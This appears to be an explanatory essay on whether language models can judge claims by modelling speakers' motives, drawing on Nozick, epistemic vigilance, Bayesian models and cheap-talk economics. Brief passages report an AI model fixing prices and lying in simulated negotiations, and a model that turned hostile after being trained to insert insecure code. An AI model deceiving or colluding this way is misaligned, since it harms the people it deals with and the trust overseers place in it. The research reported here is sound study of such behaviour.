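# Can language models track truth? Speakers' motives and the evaluation of claims

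## What do truth tracking and a model of motives mean?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to act as an assistant. Most of the text it learns from comes from people who had a reason for writing it, such as informing a reader, selling something or winning an argument. One criticism is that nobody can judge such text without understanding those reasons, that language models have no usable understanding of them, and that they therefore cannot tell true claims from false ones. This argument depends on what it means to track the truth and to have a model of motives.

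Two people recommend the same vacuum cleaner to a buyer in the same words: "It's the best you can get for the money." One is an old friend who owns the machine, and the other is a seller who earns a commission on every sale. The buyer cannot try it before paying. Since the recommendations are identical, any reason to trust one more than the other must come from what the buyer knows about the speakers.

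### Nozick's two conditionals

A listener who believes the recommendation and turns out to be right may just have been lucky. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a text abridged from the philosopher's 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, proposed two conditions to exclude luck of this kind. With p for the claim and S for the person who believes it, they are:

- If p were false, S would not believe p.
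- If p were true, S would believe p.

A true belief "tracks the truth" when both conditionals hold. These conditionals concern only situations close to the actual one. It is enough that S would not hold the belief in the situation that would have come about if p had been false, even if some other conceivable trick could fool S.

If a listener believes whatever sellers say, their belief that the vacuum cleaner is a good buy does not track the truth, even if the machine happens to be excellent. The seller would have praised a bad machine too, because the commission does not depend on quality, and the listener would have believed the praise. A listener who dismisses everything sellers say is never fooled by them, but also never learns from them, even when the machine is good and the seller says so.

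Nozick's argument for the second conditional uses a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. A dictator is killed and the newspapers print the story. Later editions, and all the other media, falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the original story. Because that person would have given up the belief on hearing the denials, Nozick concludes that the belief does not properly track the facts.

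Whether a belief tracks the truth also depends on the surroundings. Nozick discusses a driver, Henry, who sees a barn and believes it is a barn. If the region is full of papier-mâché copies, Henry does not know this, because he would have believed the same of a copy. If the copies are all in another country, he may well know. Similarly, a habit of trusting shopkeepers may track the truth in a village where they are honest and fail in a market full of paid endorsements, even though the listener has not changed.

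One refinement ties tracking to how S formed the belief. *Is Knowledge Safe?* (Baumann, 2008) discusses Nozick's example of a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, her family would tell her he was well to spare her, and she would believe them. She surely still knows he is well, because she is looking at him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* therefore gives the first conditional relative to a method: if p were false, S would not believe p by that method. The grandmother's belief meets this condition when she forms it by looking at him, but would not if she relied on her family's well-meant reports.

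The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998) gives the standard objection to the theory as a definition of knowledge, which is that a person could know a conjunction without knowing one of its parts. This is a serious fault in a definition of knowledge, but it matters little when tracking is used to measure how closely someone's judgement follows the facts.

Nozick's conditionals are about a single belief. For a listener who hears thousands of claims, the practical counterpart is a pair of rates: H, the share of true claims the listener accepts, and F, the share of false ones. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, a study of how language models respond when users contradict them, use signal detection theory to separate two things that such rates mix together. Discrimination is how much more readily the listener accepts true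 claims than false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A second quantity, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures how readily someone accepts claims in general, and is negative for credulous people. Someone who accepts 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones has a d′ of about 0.44. Someone who accepts 60% and 10% has a d′ of about 1.53, and is much better at telling true claims from false ones despite accepting fewer true claims.

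### Stating truths, encoding them, judging claims, caring

People who ask whether a language model tracks truth can have different abilities in mind. The most visible is stating truths. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system truthful if what it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if what it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, but a truthful system need not be both. For example, a model could state only truths by repeating a carefully checked encyclopedia, even if it could not itself tell a true entry from a false one.

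A model might also have an internal state that varies with truth. Its internal activations could differ systematically between true and false sentences it reads, and a researcher could detect the difference with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Such a state need not affect what the model says later.

Caring about truth is an aim, and it is separate from the ability to tell what is true. *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith set out the character that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, treats honesty as partly the practice of "continually tracking the truth and refusing to deceive yourself". It uses "truthful" for asserting only what one believes, which Evans and colleagues call "honest". This is the developer's stated hope, and the document acknowledges that the models' behaviour may fall short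 of it. A person can care deeply about truth and still be very gullible, and a spam filter can sort fraud from honest mail without caring about anything.

The argument from motives is about how a model judges other people's claims, and whether it accepts them if they are true and not if they are false. "Accept" needs defining when the listener is a machine. Evans and colleagues take no firm position on what it means for an AI system to have a belief, but they expect a good account to ascribe beliefs that predict what the system does where it acts competently, and that correspond naturally to the computations behind that behaviour. On this reading, a model has accepted the seller's claim if it goes on to rank the vacuum cleaner above its rivals, or orders one when a user has sent it shopping, but not if it merely repeats the claim.

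### What makes a speaker reliable

A speaker is reliable to the extent that their assertions separate true claims from false ones. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) breaks this into two requirements. The speaker must be competent, which means having genuine information on the matter, and benevolent, which here means intending to share that information with this audience. A friend may be more benevolent than a seller but less competent, since a seller who has handled hundreds of vacuum cleaners probably knows more about them than a friend who has owned one.

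Neither quality is a fixed trait. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who is generally trustworthy about Japanese prints but less so when she is selling one of her own, even though she knows just as much about prints then.

Benevolence also has a broader everyday sense, the weight a speaker gives to the listener's interests, which is more useful for comparing a friend with a seller. It usually gives the speaker a reason to tell the truth, but the grandmother's relatives would lie to her because they care about her interests.

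A speaker's motive is what moves them to say something, and it has two parts. The intention is what the speaker is trying to bring about in the listener, such as informing or misleading them. The incentive is what the speaker stands to gain or lose if the listener believes the claim or acts on it. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), a pair of experiments on how people take advice, varied the two separately in a set-up close to the vacuum cleaner case. In one scenario, participants imagined that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner had done a lot of research and then recommended a credit card to them, earning a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. The relationship was varied to change how benevolent the speaker seemed, and the bonus to change the incentive. Participants then rated how far they agreed that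 the card was much better for them than other cards.

An incentive does not always count against a claim. If the friend is about to move in with the listener and share the vacuum cleaner, the friend has an incentive to recommend a good one. In the same experiments, incentives raised trust when the speaker and listener shared the pay-off. How much a commission should lower the probability a listener assigns to a claim depends on the speaker's benevolence as well as on the money.

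Judging a speaker is also different from checking each of the speaker's sentences. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues describe an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. Every sentence would pass a fact-check, but a listener who didn't consider why the investigator chose those facts would still get a false picture of the drug.

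Sperber and colleagues use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the capacities that protect listeners from being misinformed, accidentally or deliberately. They argue that these capacities matter because listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect in the listener and may do that best by saying something false. People's interests overlap a good deal but seldom match exactly, so communication would stop benefiting listeners who had no defence against misinformation.

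Vigilance is not distrust. Sperber and colleagues set it against blind trust, and compare it to walking down a crowded street: people stroll along at ease among strangers because everyone is keeping half an eye on where everyone else is going. It has two targets. A listener can assess the source, asking whom to believe, or the content, asking what to believe. If the seller hands over test results that the listener can check, the results can do the persuading and the seller's character matters less. (Philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs any positive grounds for trusting a speaker in the first place.)

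*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "motivational vigilance" for the part of epistemic vigilance that adjusts trust to a speaker's intentions and incentives. Having only text, with no face or voice to go by, is probably less of a handicap for this kind of vigilance than it sounds. Sperber and colleagues report that people, including trained professionals, find it hard to detect lies from non-verbal behaviour, and direct attention to the situation, the people involved and the topic. Much of that information can be written down.

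### How a claim reaches a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a language model. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes an immense quantity of text. Whenever a prediction is wrong, a learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. By the end, the model can predict the most likely next word from the words before it, as Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) explains. The model does not store its training text as a database would, and it cannot consult that text later.

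Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers may train it on examples of good responses, or reward outputs that human raters prefer. For mathematics and programming, they can also check answers and reward the correct ones.

A claim can therefore reach a model by two routes. The first is training, which can absorb the claim into the weights. If ten thousand web pages praise the vacuum cleaner, pretraining may leave some trace of the praise, but the fact that sellers wrote most of those pages is retained only if it left a trace too. Developers can filter the pages before training, and they do remove duplicates and harmful material, but the network trains on whatever remains.

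The other route is the prompt, the text a model receives at the time of use, such as the user's question, a document the user has pasted in, or a web page that a search tool has fetched. A claim in the prompt comes with context, such as the user's words "my friend says" or the label "sponsored" on a page, and the model can take that into account before it answers. How it interprets the label still depends on its weights, since it learned in training what a sponsor is. But the two routes can fail independently. A model might be careful with a sales page in its prompt, yet repeat claims it learned from sales pages in training when a user asks for a good vacuum cleaner.

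### Knowing about a motive and using it

If a user pastes both recommendations into a prompt, a model can represent the speakers' motives at three levels, and only the highest is directly relevant to truth tracking.

The least demanding grade is answering questions about motives. The model names the seller when asked who gains from a sale. A more demanding grade is encoding motives internally. As the model processes the seller's sentence, its activations carry information about the commission or about what the seller is trying to achieve, and a probe can read that information even though nobody has asked about it. The most demanding grade is letting the motive change what the model believes. The model is then less confident that the machine is good value when praise for it comes from the seller than when the same praise comes from someone else. The representation is usable only at this grade,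 in that it both carries information about the speaker and guides the model's judgement of the claim.

People can meet one grade without meeting another. They may know that an advertisement is an advertisement and buy the product anyway. Wu and colleagues measured the first and last grades separately in language models. They asked each model how benevolent it took various speakers to be and how attractive it found their incentives. They also recorded an "influence score", the extent to which each speaker's recommendation affected the model's opinion of the product. A model could do well on the direct questions and still be influenced equally by every speaker.

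A language model can shift its judgment in the right direction for a shallow reason. If it marked down any text containing the word "commission", it would handle the friend and the seller correctly, but it would also mark down a seller who truthfully said, "I get no commission on this one, and it's the one I use at home." To distinguish a model of motives from a reaction to a word, an experimenter has to change the speaker's motive while keeping the recommendation fixed, and also change the wording while keeping the motive fixed.

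## Why might language models be unable to judge speakers?

The case against language models starts from how developers train them and ends with what models can know. It has five steps:

1. Training rewards a model for predicting text, not for getting at the truth.
2. So a model weighs a claim by how often the claim appears in its training text.
3. A model has no usable representation of who is speaking and why.
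4. Without such a representation, nobody can assess how reliable a speaker's statements are.
5. So language models cannot track truth.

The statement about training is empirical. It is plainly true of pretraining but fits post-training less well, since developers also reward correct answers in mathematics and programming. The claims about frequency and about speakers are also empirical, and experiments on models could refute either. The claim that judging reliability requires a picture of the speaker is mostly conceptual, because it concerns what the task involves for any listener, human or machine. It holds at most for claims the listener cannot check, since a buyer who takes the vacuum cleaner home for a week's trial can ignore the seller.

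The inference in step 2 needs its own argument. A model might weigh claims by frequency, but it might also use a subtler method if that predicted text better. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann argue that tracking truth can help a model predict text. Only experiments can show what models do with repeated claims.

### Hargadon's prolific liar

In the essay *Truth and AI*, Hargadon (2026) argues that truth enters training "only sideways", to the extent that true statements are also common and consistent. Models should therefore do well on settled questions, where the right answer is usually the most frequent one, and badly on contested questions, where the most frequent answer may come from whichever side has more money or persistence.

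Hargadon's main example is a source that people catch lying. When people learn that a company buried a trial result, they drop that claim and also lower their trust in what the company says about its next drug and related topics. A language model, Hargadon writes, "does not keep a ledger of who has been honest". It aggregates its training text, so a liar who publishes a great deal makes the lie a more likely output. Repetition also makes statements feel truer to people (psychologists call this the illusory truth effect), but they can partly correct for it by noticing bad faith and discounting the source.

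If models do work this way, their beliefs about the vacuum cleaner fail Nozick's first conditional, because the manufacturer would have paid for just as many pages of praise if the machine were bad.

The essay reports no experiments, and models may have a record of who has lied. When a company is caught lying, journalists and regulators write about it, and their pages enter the training text too. Learning to predict those pages might make a model less likely to repeat the company's other claims. The model might also learn about the scandal and still repeat what the company's brochures claim.

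Hargadon also weakens the argument by conceding that models "are not pure parrots" and that they build internal representations that generalise beyond anything in their training text, but argues that being able to generate an argument is different from being able to tell whether it is true. That is right, but a system that forms general representations from text could also represent which sources mislead. We cannot tell from the training objective alone whether it does.

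### Bender and Koller on form without intent

An older argument denies that text could ever supply what is missing. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, separate the form of language, meaning its marks and sounds, from its meaning. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) sets out their definition:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs, each joining an expression to a communicative intent, which is what a speaker might use the expression to get across. Training text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system trained on it alone cannot learn which intents the expressions are paired with.

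They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages along an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict how each of them replies, although it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected those words with bears or sticks.

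*On Degrees of Freedom* points out that the conclusion follows from the definition of meaning. Because meaning is defined to include intents, a system that deals only in forms does not understand it. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), an earlier reply, warns against resting so much on one strict definition. How much information about intents the forms carry is a factual question, and they seem to carry a fair amount. A reviewer who writes "the company sent me this one for free" has stated an incentive, and a reader can take it into account without having met the reviewer. Understanding what someone means also differs from understanding why they say it. A buyer may understand the vacuum seller's sentence perfectly without knowing about the commission.

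In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a later version of this view. They hold that models cannot form the intentions that would give their own outputs meaning and, citing Bender and Koller, that models cannot interpret the communicative intentions of others. Part of their argument is that software converts text to numerical codes before a model processes it, and "bat" gets the same code whether the writer meant an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue instead that words in training text have a history of meaningful use in a community, which is enough for a model's words to refer to things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker's specific intention is still needed to settle what an ambiguous word means.

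The point about codes is correct for the input, but a model then processes each word in the light of the words before it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested what information remains after that processing. The test used pairs of messages that ended in identical words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." An earlier clause showed either that the sender was proud and wanted recognition, or that the sender wanted blunt criticism. Kwon trained a probe to distinguish the two from the model's internal state just before it would reply. In a small model from the Qwen family, the probe was 100% accurate at its best layer, even on phrasings absent from its training data, while a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance.

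The same probe reached 99% on two models that had only been pretrained, so learning to predict text was enough to produce an internal state that varies with what a sender wants. This is evidence against the idea that a model trained on text can't detect a sender's intention, though it doesn't refute the thesis that a model's own outputs lack meaning.

### Tiehen's argument from causation

The philosopher Tiehen reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026). Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict behaviour from them. Tiehen argues that language models have no theory of mind because it is a causal theory and models cannot learn causal relations. Tiehen is mainly interested in showing that models therefore cannot assert anything, but a listener with no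 concept of intention could not consider a speaker's intentions either.

The claim about causes draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts questions into a ladder with three rungs:

- **Association**, P(y | x): how likely is y when we observe x?
- **Intervention**, P(y | do(x)): how likely is y if someone steps in and sets x?
- **Counterfactuals**, P(yₓ | x′, y′): given that x′ and y′ actually happened, how likely is it that y would have happened if someone had set x instead?

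Tiehen illustrates the gap between the rungs with records from Murcia, in Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, the chance of rain on a given day was 71% higher when the town's church had held prayers for rain within the past month. The economists who studied the records believe that drought led people to pray, and that drought in that region also tends to come before rain. But the correlation would also fit if prayer brought rain. Pearl holds that no amount of such data is enough to tell which explanation is right, so a learner must bring some causal assumptions of its own. Tiehen argues that standard language models start with none.

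Pearl qualified this view in the same interview that Tiehen cites for it. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked whether AI was still stuck on the bottom rung, and Pearl replied that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". Unlike rainfall records, text is full of causal statements. People write "I replaced the filter and the suction came back", and they write about what would have happened if they hadn't. Pearl still held that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would not carry a solution over to a new problem with the same structure. That is an empirical claim about a 2023 system, which is much weaker than a proof that learning is impossible.

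Experiments suggest that a model trained passively can still learn to discover new causal links, provided it can experiment at test time. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent purely to imitate an expert that experimented on five linked variables and then used the findings to reach a goal. The variable D never influenced the variable E in the training examples, but when it did in the tests, the agent discovered the link and earned close to the maximum reward. A language model trained only to predict text could also extend such strategies to new cases when given a few worked examples with explanations.

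Recent results show that models can reason on the upper rungs, but less well. *METER* (2026), a test of causal reasoning about written passages, finds that models' accuracy drops as the questions move from identifying causes to interventions and then to counterfactuals. The drop is smaller for models trained to reason at length. People scored 95.8%, 92.8% and 91.0% on the same three levels. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues, much as Tiehen does, that training data record what happened under actual conditions, so a model learns the outcomes that occurred and has to guess at the rest. This helps to explain why counterfactuals are hard, but Pearl's point about text still applies, since writers routinely describe unrealised possibilities.

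Tiehen next makes an assumption about psychology, that theory of mind is a causal theory. On this account, people understand a state such as pain through its causal role. For example, bodily damage causes pain, and pain causes anxiety. Someone could learn the word "pain" from such statements, but only if they understood "causes". A rival account, simulation theory, holds that people understand others by using their own minds to imitate them. Tiehen openly sets it aside and invites readers who prefer it to treat the argument as conditional on the causal account.

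Judging a seller may not require the upper rungs. As Tiehen notes, prayer in Murcia was good evidence of rain whether or not it caused any. A listener who has noticed that commissioned praise often turns out to be false can likewise discount it without knowing why it is false. The listener needs only P(claim true | speaker earns a commission), which is a matter of association. Causal knowledge matters when circumstances change, such as when a shop abolishes commissions. If the money was making its sellers exaggerate, their praise should become more reliable. But if commissions were common only because manufacturers of poor machines had to offer them, the praise is no truer than before, because the machines are still poor.

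Anyone who concludes that models lack theory of mind also has to explain why they do well on many psychological tests. Tiehen argues that models learn statistical relations among words such as "belief" and "pain", which appear in the text, whereas people have to infer mental states they can't see. This doesn't easily explain another of Kwon's experiments, in which the senders never named what they wanted. A sender who mentioned that the object was a birthday present for their mother presumably wanted appreciation, and one who was putting it in a portfolio wanted scrutiny. Probes on six models still identified the intention in 87% to 95% of cases. It could be identified from word counts alone in 65%, so vocabulary explains only part of the result.

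Tiehen also argues that if models regularly lied to people or threatened them to achieve their goals, this would be far better evidence of theory of mind than any benchmark, but finds the existing evidence of such behaviour "very underwhelming". Since then, researchers at Anthropic have reported that Claude Opus 4.6, when told to maximise profits in a simulated business, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. By Tiehen's standard, this counts against the argument. However, the standard may be too lenient, because a model might have learned how negotiators lie in the same statistical way that Tiehen thinks it learned to answer test questions.

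### Andreas on predicting many authors

Andreas (2022) starts from the same training objective in *Language Models as Agent Models* and draws the opposite conclusion. People with different beliefs and aims wrote the training text, so a model can better predict the rest of a document if it infers what sort of person wrote the beginning.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose 90% of the pages about the vacuum cleaner are sales pages, which all praise it, and 10% come from a repair forum, where 20% of pages do. Overall, 92% of the pages contain praise. A model that used only this overall frequency would assign praise a probability of 0.92 on every page, even on the forum. A model that recognised the forum from its opening lines would assign praise a probability of 0.2 there. Pretraining penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to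 the text that came next. Recognising the source cuts the average penalty from about 0.28 to 0.05. Pretraining therefore does not reward a model for weighing claims by raw frequency when there are clues to the source.

Andreas describes writers with a standard model of action, in which a writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces an utterance. The language model is given only the utterances, so it has to infer the rest from them. Someone who writes "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" holds a rare and presumably false belief. To continue the sentence plausibly, the model has to predict what else such a person would believe, and most people's beliefs about rutabagas don't help much with that.

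Andreas claims that language models sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions while predicting text. Andreas also claims that these representations then affect what the models write, much as people's intentions affect what they say.

A toy experiment illustrates both. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author. Type A believes one set of propositions, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles, which were not labeled by author type. When the network produced articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the other 36% only with an O-type author. A probe that read the network's internal state halfway through an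 article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to its average for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

The encyclopedia's writers have beliefs but no motives, and none of them lies. They recite random facts, whereas real writers, as Andreas acknowledges, write to achieve something. The network learned to recognise who was writing but not who was right, since nothing in the encyclopedia favours A's propositions over B's. So the experiment shows that prediction can teach a network to recognise sources without anyone labelling them, which the argument from motives seems to rule out, but it does not show that the network can judge those sources.

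Andreas also discusses experiments on real models, though these models are now old. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activity predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Setting that unit to a fixed value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. In 2022, Lin and colleagues asked models questions that invite popular misconceptions. With an ordinary prompt, the models answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. That rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The models could therefore give more true answers than they gave by default, and the kind of author they were imitating affected how many they gave.

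Training to predict text rewards a model for representing speakers' motives only where those motives leave traces in text. A seller who loves a vacuum cleaner and one who despises it may write the same product page. If nothing later in the text separates them, telling them apart doesn't improve the model's predictions. Liars who are clumsy or get caught do leave traces, such as angry reviews and court reports, but successful liars, whom a buyer most needs to detect, leave far fewer.

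### Anthropic's account of personas

Andreas was writing about models that continue documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, applies the idea to the assistants people use now. On their account, a model learns in pretraining to simulate a huge range of characters, real and fictional. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character.

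One of their examples is close to the question of motives. They gave a pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda wants a reference for a senior job from David, a former colleague who secretly wants the same job. In the model's continuation, he gives her a lukewarm reference and her chances fade. To write this, the model had to use the fact that a speaker's interests can distort what he says. This is a single story, though, and writing a biased reference is easier than spotting one when the text never mentions the rivalry.

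Marks and colleagues also describe experiments showing that a model trained to slip insecure code into its answers to ordinary programming requests may start expressing a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Training on essentially the same answers does not have this effect if the requests explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by what the answers imply about their author. Slipping in insecure code unasked suggests malice, but writing it on request suggests only that the author is following instructions. If they are right, what a model learns from identical words depends on the motive behind them. A more modest explanation is that the model trained on explicit requests just learns to write insecure code when someone asks for it.

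Marks and colleagues leave open how complete their account is. They discuss behaviour that hardly looks like a character's, as when a model computes that 3 + 5 = 8, denies it in its answer and then apologises. They attribute such cases to limits in the model's ability to play a character. They also warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that emerge later, which would make the evidence for their account look stronger than it is.

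On this account, the Assistant may not use what the model has learned about judging claims. The model may have learned from millions of documents how sellers exaggerate, but the Assistant could still take a sales page at face value if post-training has shaped a character who is eager to please and rarely doubts what it reads.

### "Cannot", "does not by default" and "does so unreliably"

The claim that models have no usable representation of speakers can mean that they cannot have one in principle, that they do not use one by default, or that they use one unreliably. Different evidence is relevant to each reading.

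Bender and Koller's argument and Tiehen's both depend on a claim about what any system that learns from text cannot do in principle. No number of failures can establish such a claim, but one clear counterexample refutes it. Andreas's network and Kwon's pretrained models are counterexamples for the identity of authors and for simple intentions, though not yet for deceit. Defining understanding so that no text-trained system could have it would protect the claim, but the claim would then no longer predict whether the vacuum seller will fool the model.

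"Does not by default" means that a model may have the information but not use it. Kwon found this in three of the six models. A probe could read the sender's wish for recognition perfectly, but these models respected it only 57% to 65% of the time and otherwise offered unwanted feedback. Adjusting their internal activations along a direction related to that intention raised the figure to 85% to 98%. The other three models respected the wish 82% to 93% of the time without this adjustment. All six were fairly small, and wanting praise for a birdhouse is very different from wanting to mislead a customer. Hargadon's complaint that models have "no native version" of distrust fits the "by default" reading better than the stronger one, as does the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi's claim that models mistake plausibility for reliability. If the problem is default behaviour, a better prompt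 or post-training might fix it.

"Does so unreliably" is the hardest reading to test, because single successes and failures are weak evidence for or against it. An experimenter needs acceptance rates for true and false claims across many speakers, motives and wordings, preferably with human results on the same cases for comparison. A model that discounted commissioned praise seven times in ten would refute the claim that models cannot do it, but it would still be a risky adviser for a buyer. On this reading, the argument's conclusion is also a matter of degree. Models would track truth less well than a careful listener, and the gap would depend on how many of the speakers they encounter are trying to mislead them.

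## How much does a speaker's motive reveal about a claim?

When someone says "It's the best you can get for the money", how far the listener should believe it depends on how likely that speaker was to say so if it were true and how likely if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. With T for the claim being true and A for the speaker asserting it:

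P(T | A) / P(not T | A) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(A | T) / P(A | not T)]

The left side is the odds that the claim is true after the listener has heard it, and the first bracket is the odds before. The second bracket, the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which the assertion changes the odds. If the speaker is six times as likely to praise a good vacuum cleaner as a bad one, praise turns even odds into six to one, a probability of about 0.86. If the speaker is equally likely to praise a good or a bad one, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

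The formula includes neither the speaker's sincerity nor their motives. An enthusiast who sincerely loves every vacuum cleaner has a ratio of 1, and so does a seller who would say anything to make a sale. Motives matter because they help a listener estimate the ratio, especially when the speaker has no track record, though there may be other ways to estimate it.

### From motives to words

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, showed how a listener could derive a likelihood ratio from a speaker's motives. They built on the Rational Speech Acts framework, a family of models in which a listener interprets words by considering why the speaker chose them. For example, a dog owner says "my pet barks" rather than "my pet is a mammal" because the second would also fit an elephant. Most of these models assume that the speaker wants to help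 the listener, while models of deception usually assume the opposite. Oktar and colleagues allow the speaker's motives to fall anywhere between the two.

Their model has three lines. The first describes what the speaker wants:

R_joint(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

The action a is something the listener might do, such as buying the machine. The listener gains or loses R_L(a) from it, and the speaker gains or loses R_S(a). The weight λ is the speaker's benevolence. At λ = 1 the speaker cares only about the listener's outcome, and at λ = 0 only about their own.

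The second line describes what the speaker says:

P(u) ∝ exp(β × Σₐ π(a | u) × R_joint(a))

The speaker considers each possible utterance u and imagines a naive listener who takes words at face value. After hearing u, this listener takes action a with probability π(a | u), so the sum is the joint reward the speaker can expect from saying u. The speaker tends to choose utterances with a higher expected reward, and β sets how strong that tendency is. At β = 0 the speaker chooses utterances at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the one with the highest expected reward. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so dividing each value by the total gives the probabilities.

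The third line describes the vigilant listener, who runs the second line backwards:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

The listener again applies Bayes' rule. For each possible value of the product, the listener works out how likely the speaker would have been to make the statement, and weights that by how plausible the value was beforehand. A listener who is unsure about the speaker's benevolence or incentive averages over the possibilities.

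### The friend and the seller

Suppose the vacuum cleaner is equally likely to be good or bad. Buying it is worth +1 to the listener if it is good and −1 if it is bad. The speaker knows whether it is good and can say "buy" or "skip". A naive listener would do as told. "Skip" scores 0 for everyone, and β is 2.

The friend has λ = 0.9 and earns no commission. If the machine is good, "buy" has a joint reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the friend says it with probability e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + 1), or about 0.86. If the machine is bad, the joint reward is −0.9 and the probability falls to 0.14.

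The seller has λ = 0.2 and earns a commission worth 2. For a good machine, the joint reward of "buy" is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. For a bad one it is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.4, which is still far better than nothing. The seller therefore says "buy" almost every time.

| Speaker | Says "buy" if good | Says "buy" if bad | Probability it is good after "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
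| Seller | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Either, equally likely | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The last row shows a listener who can't tell the seller from the friend. Since 63% of the recommendations they hear are for good machines, this listener is not gullible overall, but they trust the seller too much and the friend too little. If listeners buy only when they are at least 60% sure a machine is good, this one buys on the seller's recommendation and the vigilant listener does not.

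The 0.63 is lower than the midpoint between 0.86 and 0.51 because the praise is a clue to who is speaking. The friend says "buy" half the time and the seller says it 96% of the time, so a listener who hears "buy" should raise the probability that the speaker is the seller from 50% to about 66%.

The same seller's "skip" would be much more informative than their "buy". Sellers of this kind rarely say "skip", but they say it about twice as often when the machine is bad as when it is good, so hearing it lowers the probability that the machine is good from 0.5 to 0.32. A listener who ignored everything the seller said would miss this evidence.

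The effect of a commission also depends on how benevolent the speaker is. If the friend earned the seller's commission, the listener's confidence after "buy" would fall only from 0.86 to 0.82. The seller's commission lowers it more, from 0.60 to 0.51. But if the shop took the commission back whenever the machine turned out to be bad, the seller's "buy" would raise the listener's confidence to 0.71, which is higher than if the seller earned no commission.

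The example assumes that the speaker knows whether the machine is good. A friend who judges vacuum cleaners wrongly three times in ten, and then speaks as before, would move the listener's probability that the machine is good only to 0.64. So a listener who understood speakers' motives perfectly would still need some idea of their competence.

### When the speaker expects doubt

In the second line of the model, the speaker addresses someone who takes words at face value. But real sellers know that buyers discount what they say, and they choose their words accordingly. Economists call this "cheap talk", messages that anyone can send freely and nobody can verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the classic analysis, looks for an equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given what the other does.

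Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a graduate course at MIT, derives the standard example. Suppose the quality of the vacuum cleaner, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller knows it. The buyer hears the seller's message and settles on an estimate, a. The buyer wants the estimate to be right, while the seller wants it to be too high by an amount b:

buyer's payoff = −(a − θ)²

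seller's payoff = −(a − θ − b)²

If the buyer believed every number, a seller with a machine of quality 0.50 and a b of 0.05 would announce 0.55. If the buyer learned to subtract 0.05, the seller would add more. The buyer therefore cannot rely on precise claims, though vague ones can still be informative. In equilibrium, the seller reveals only which of a few ranges the quality falls in, and the buyer assumes the middle of that range.

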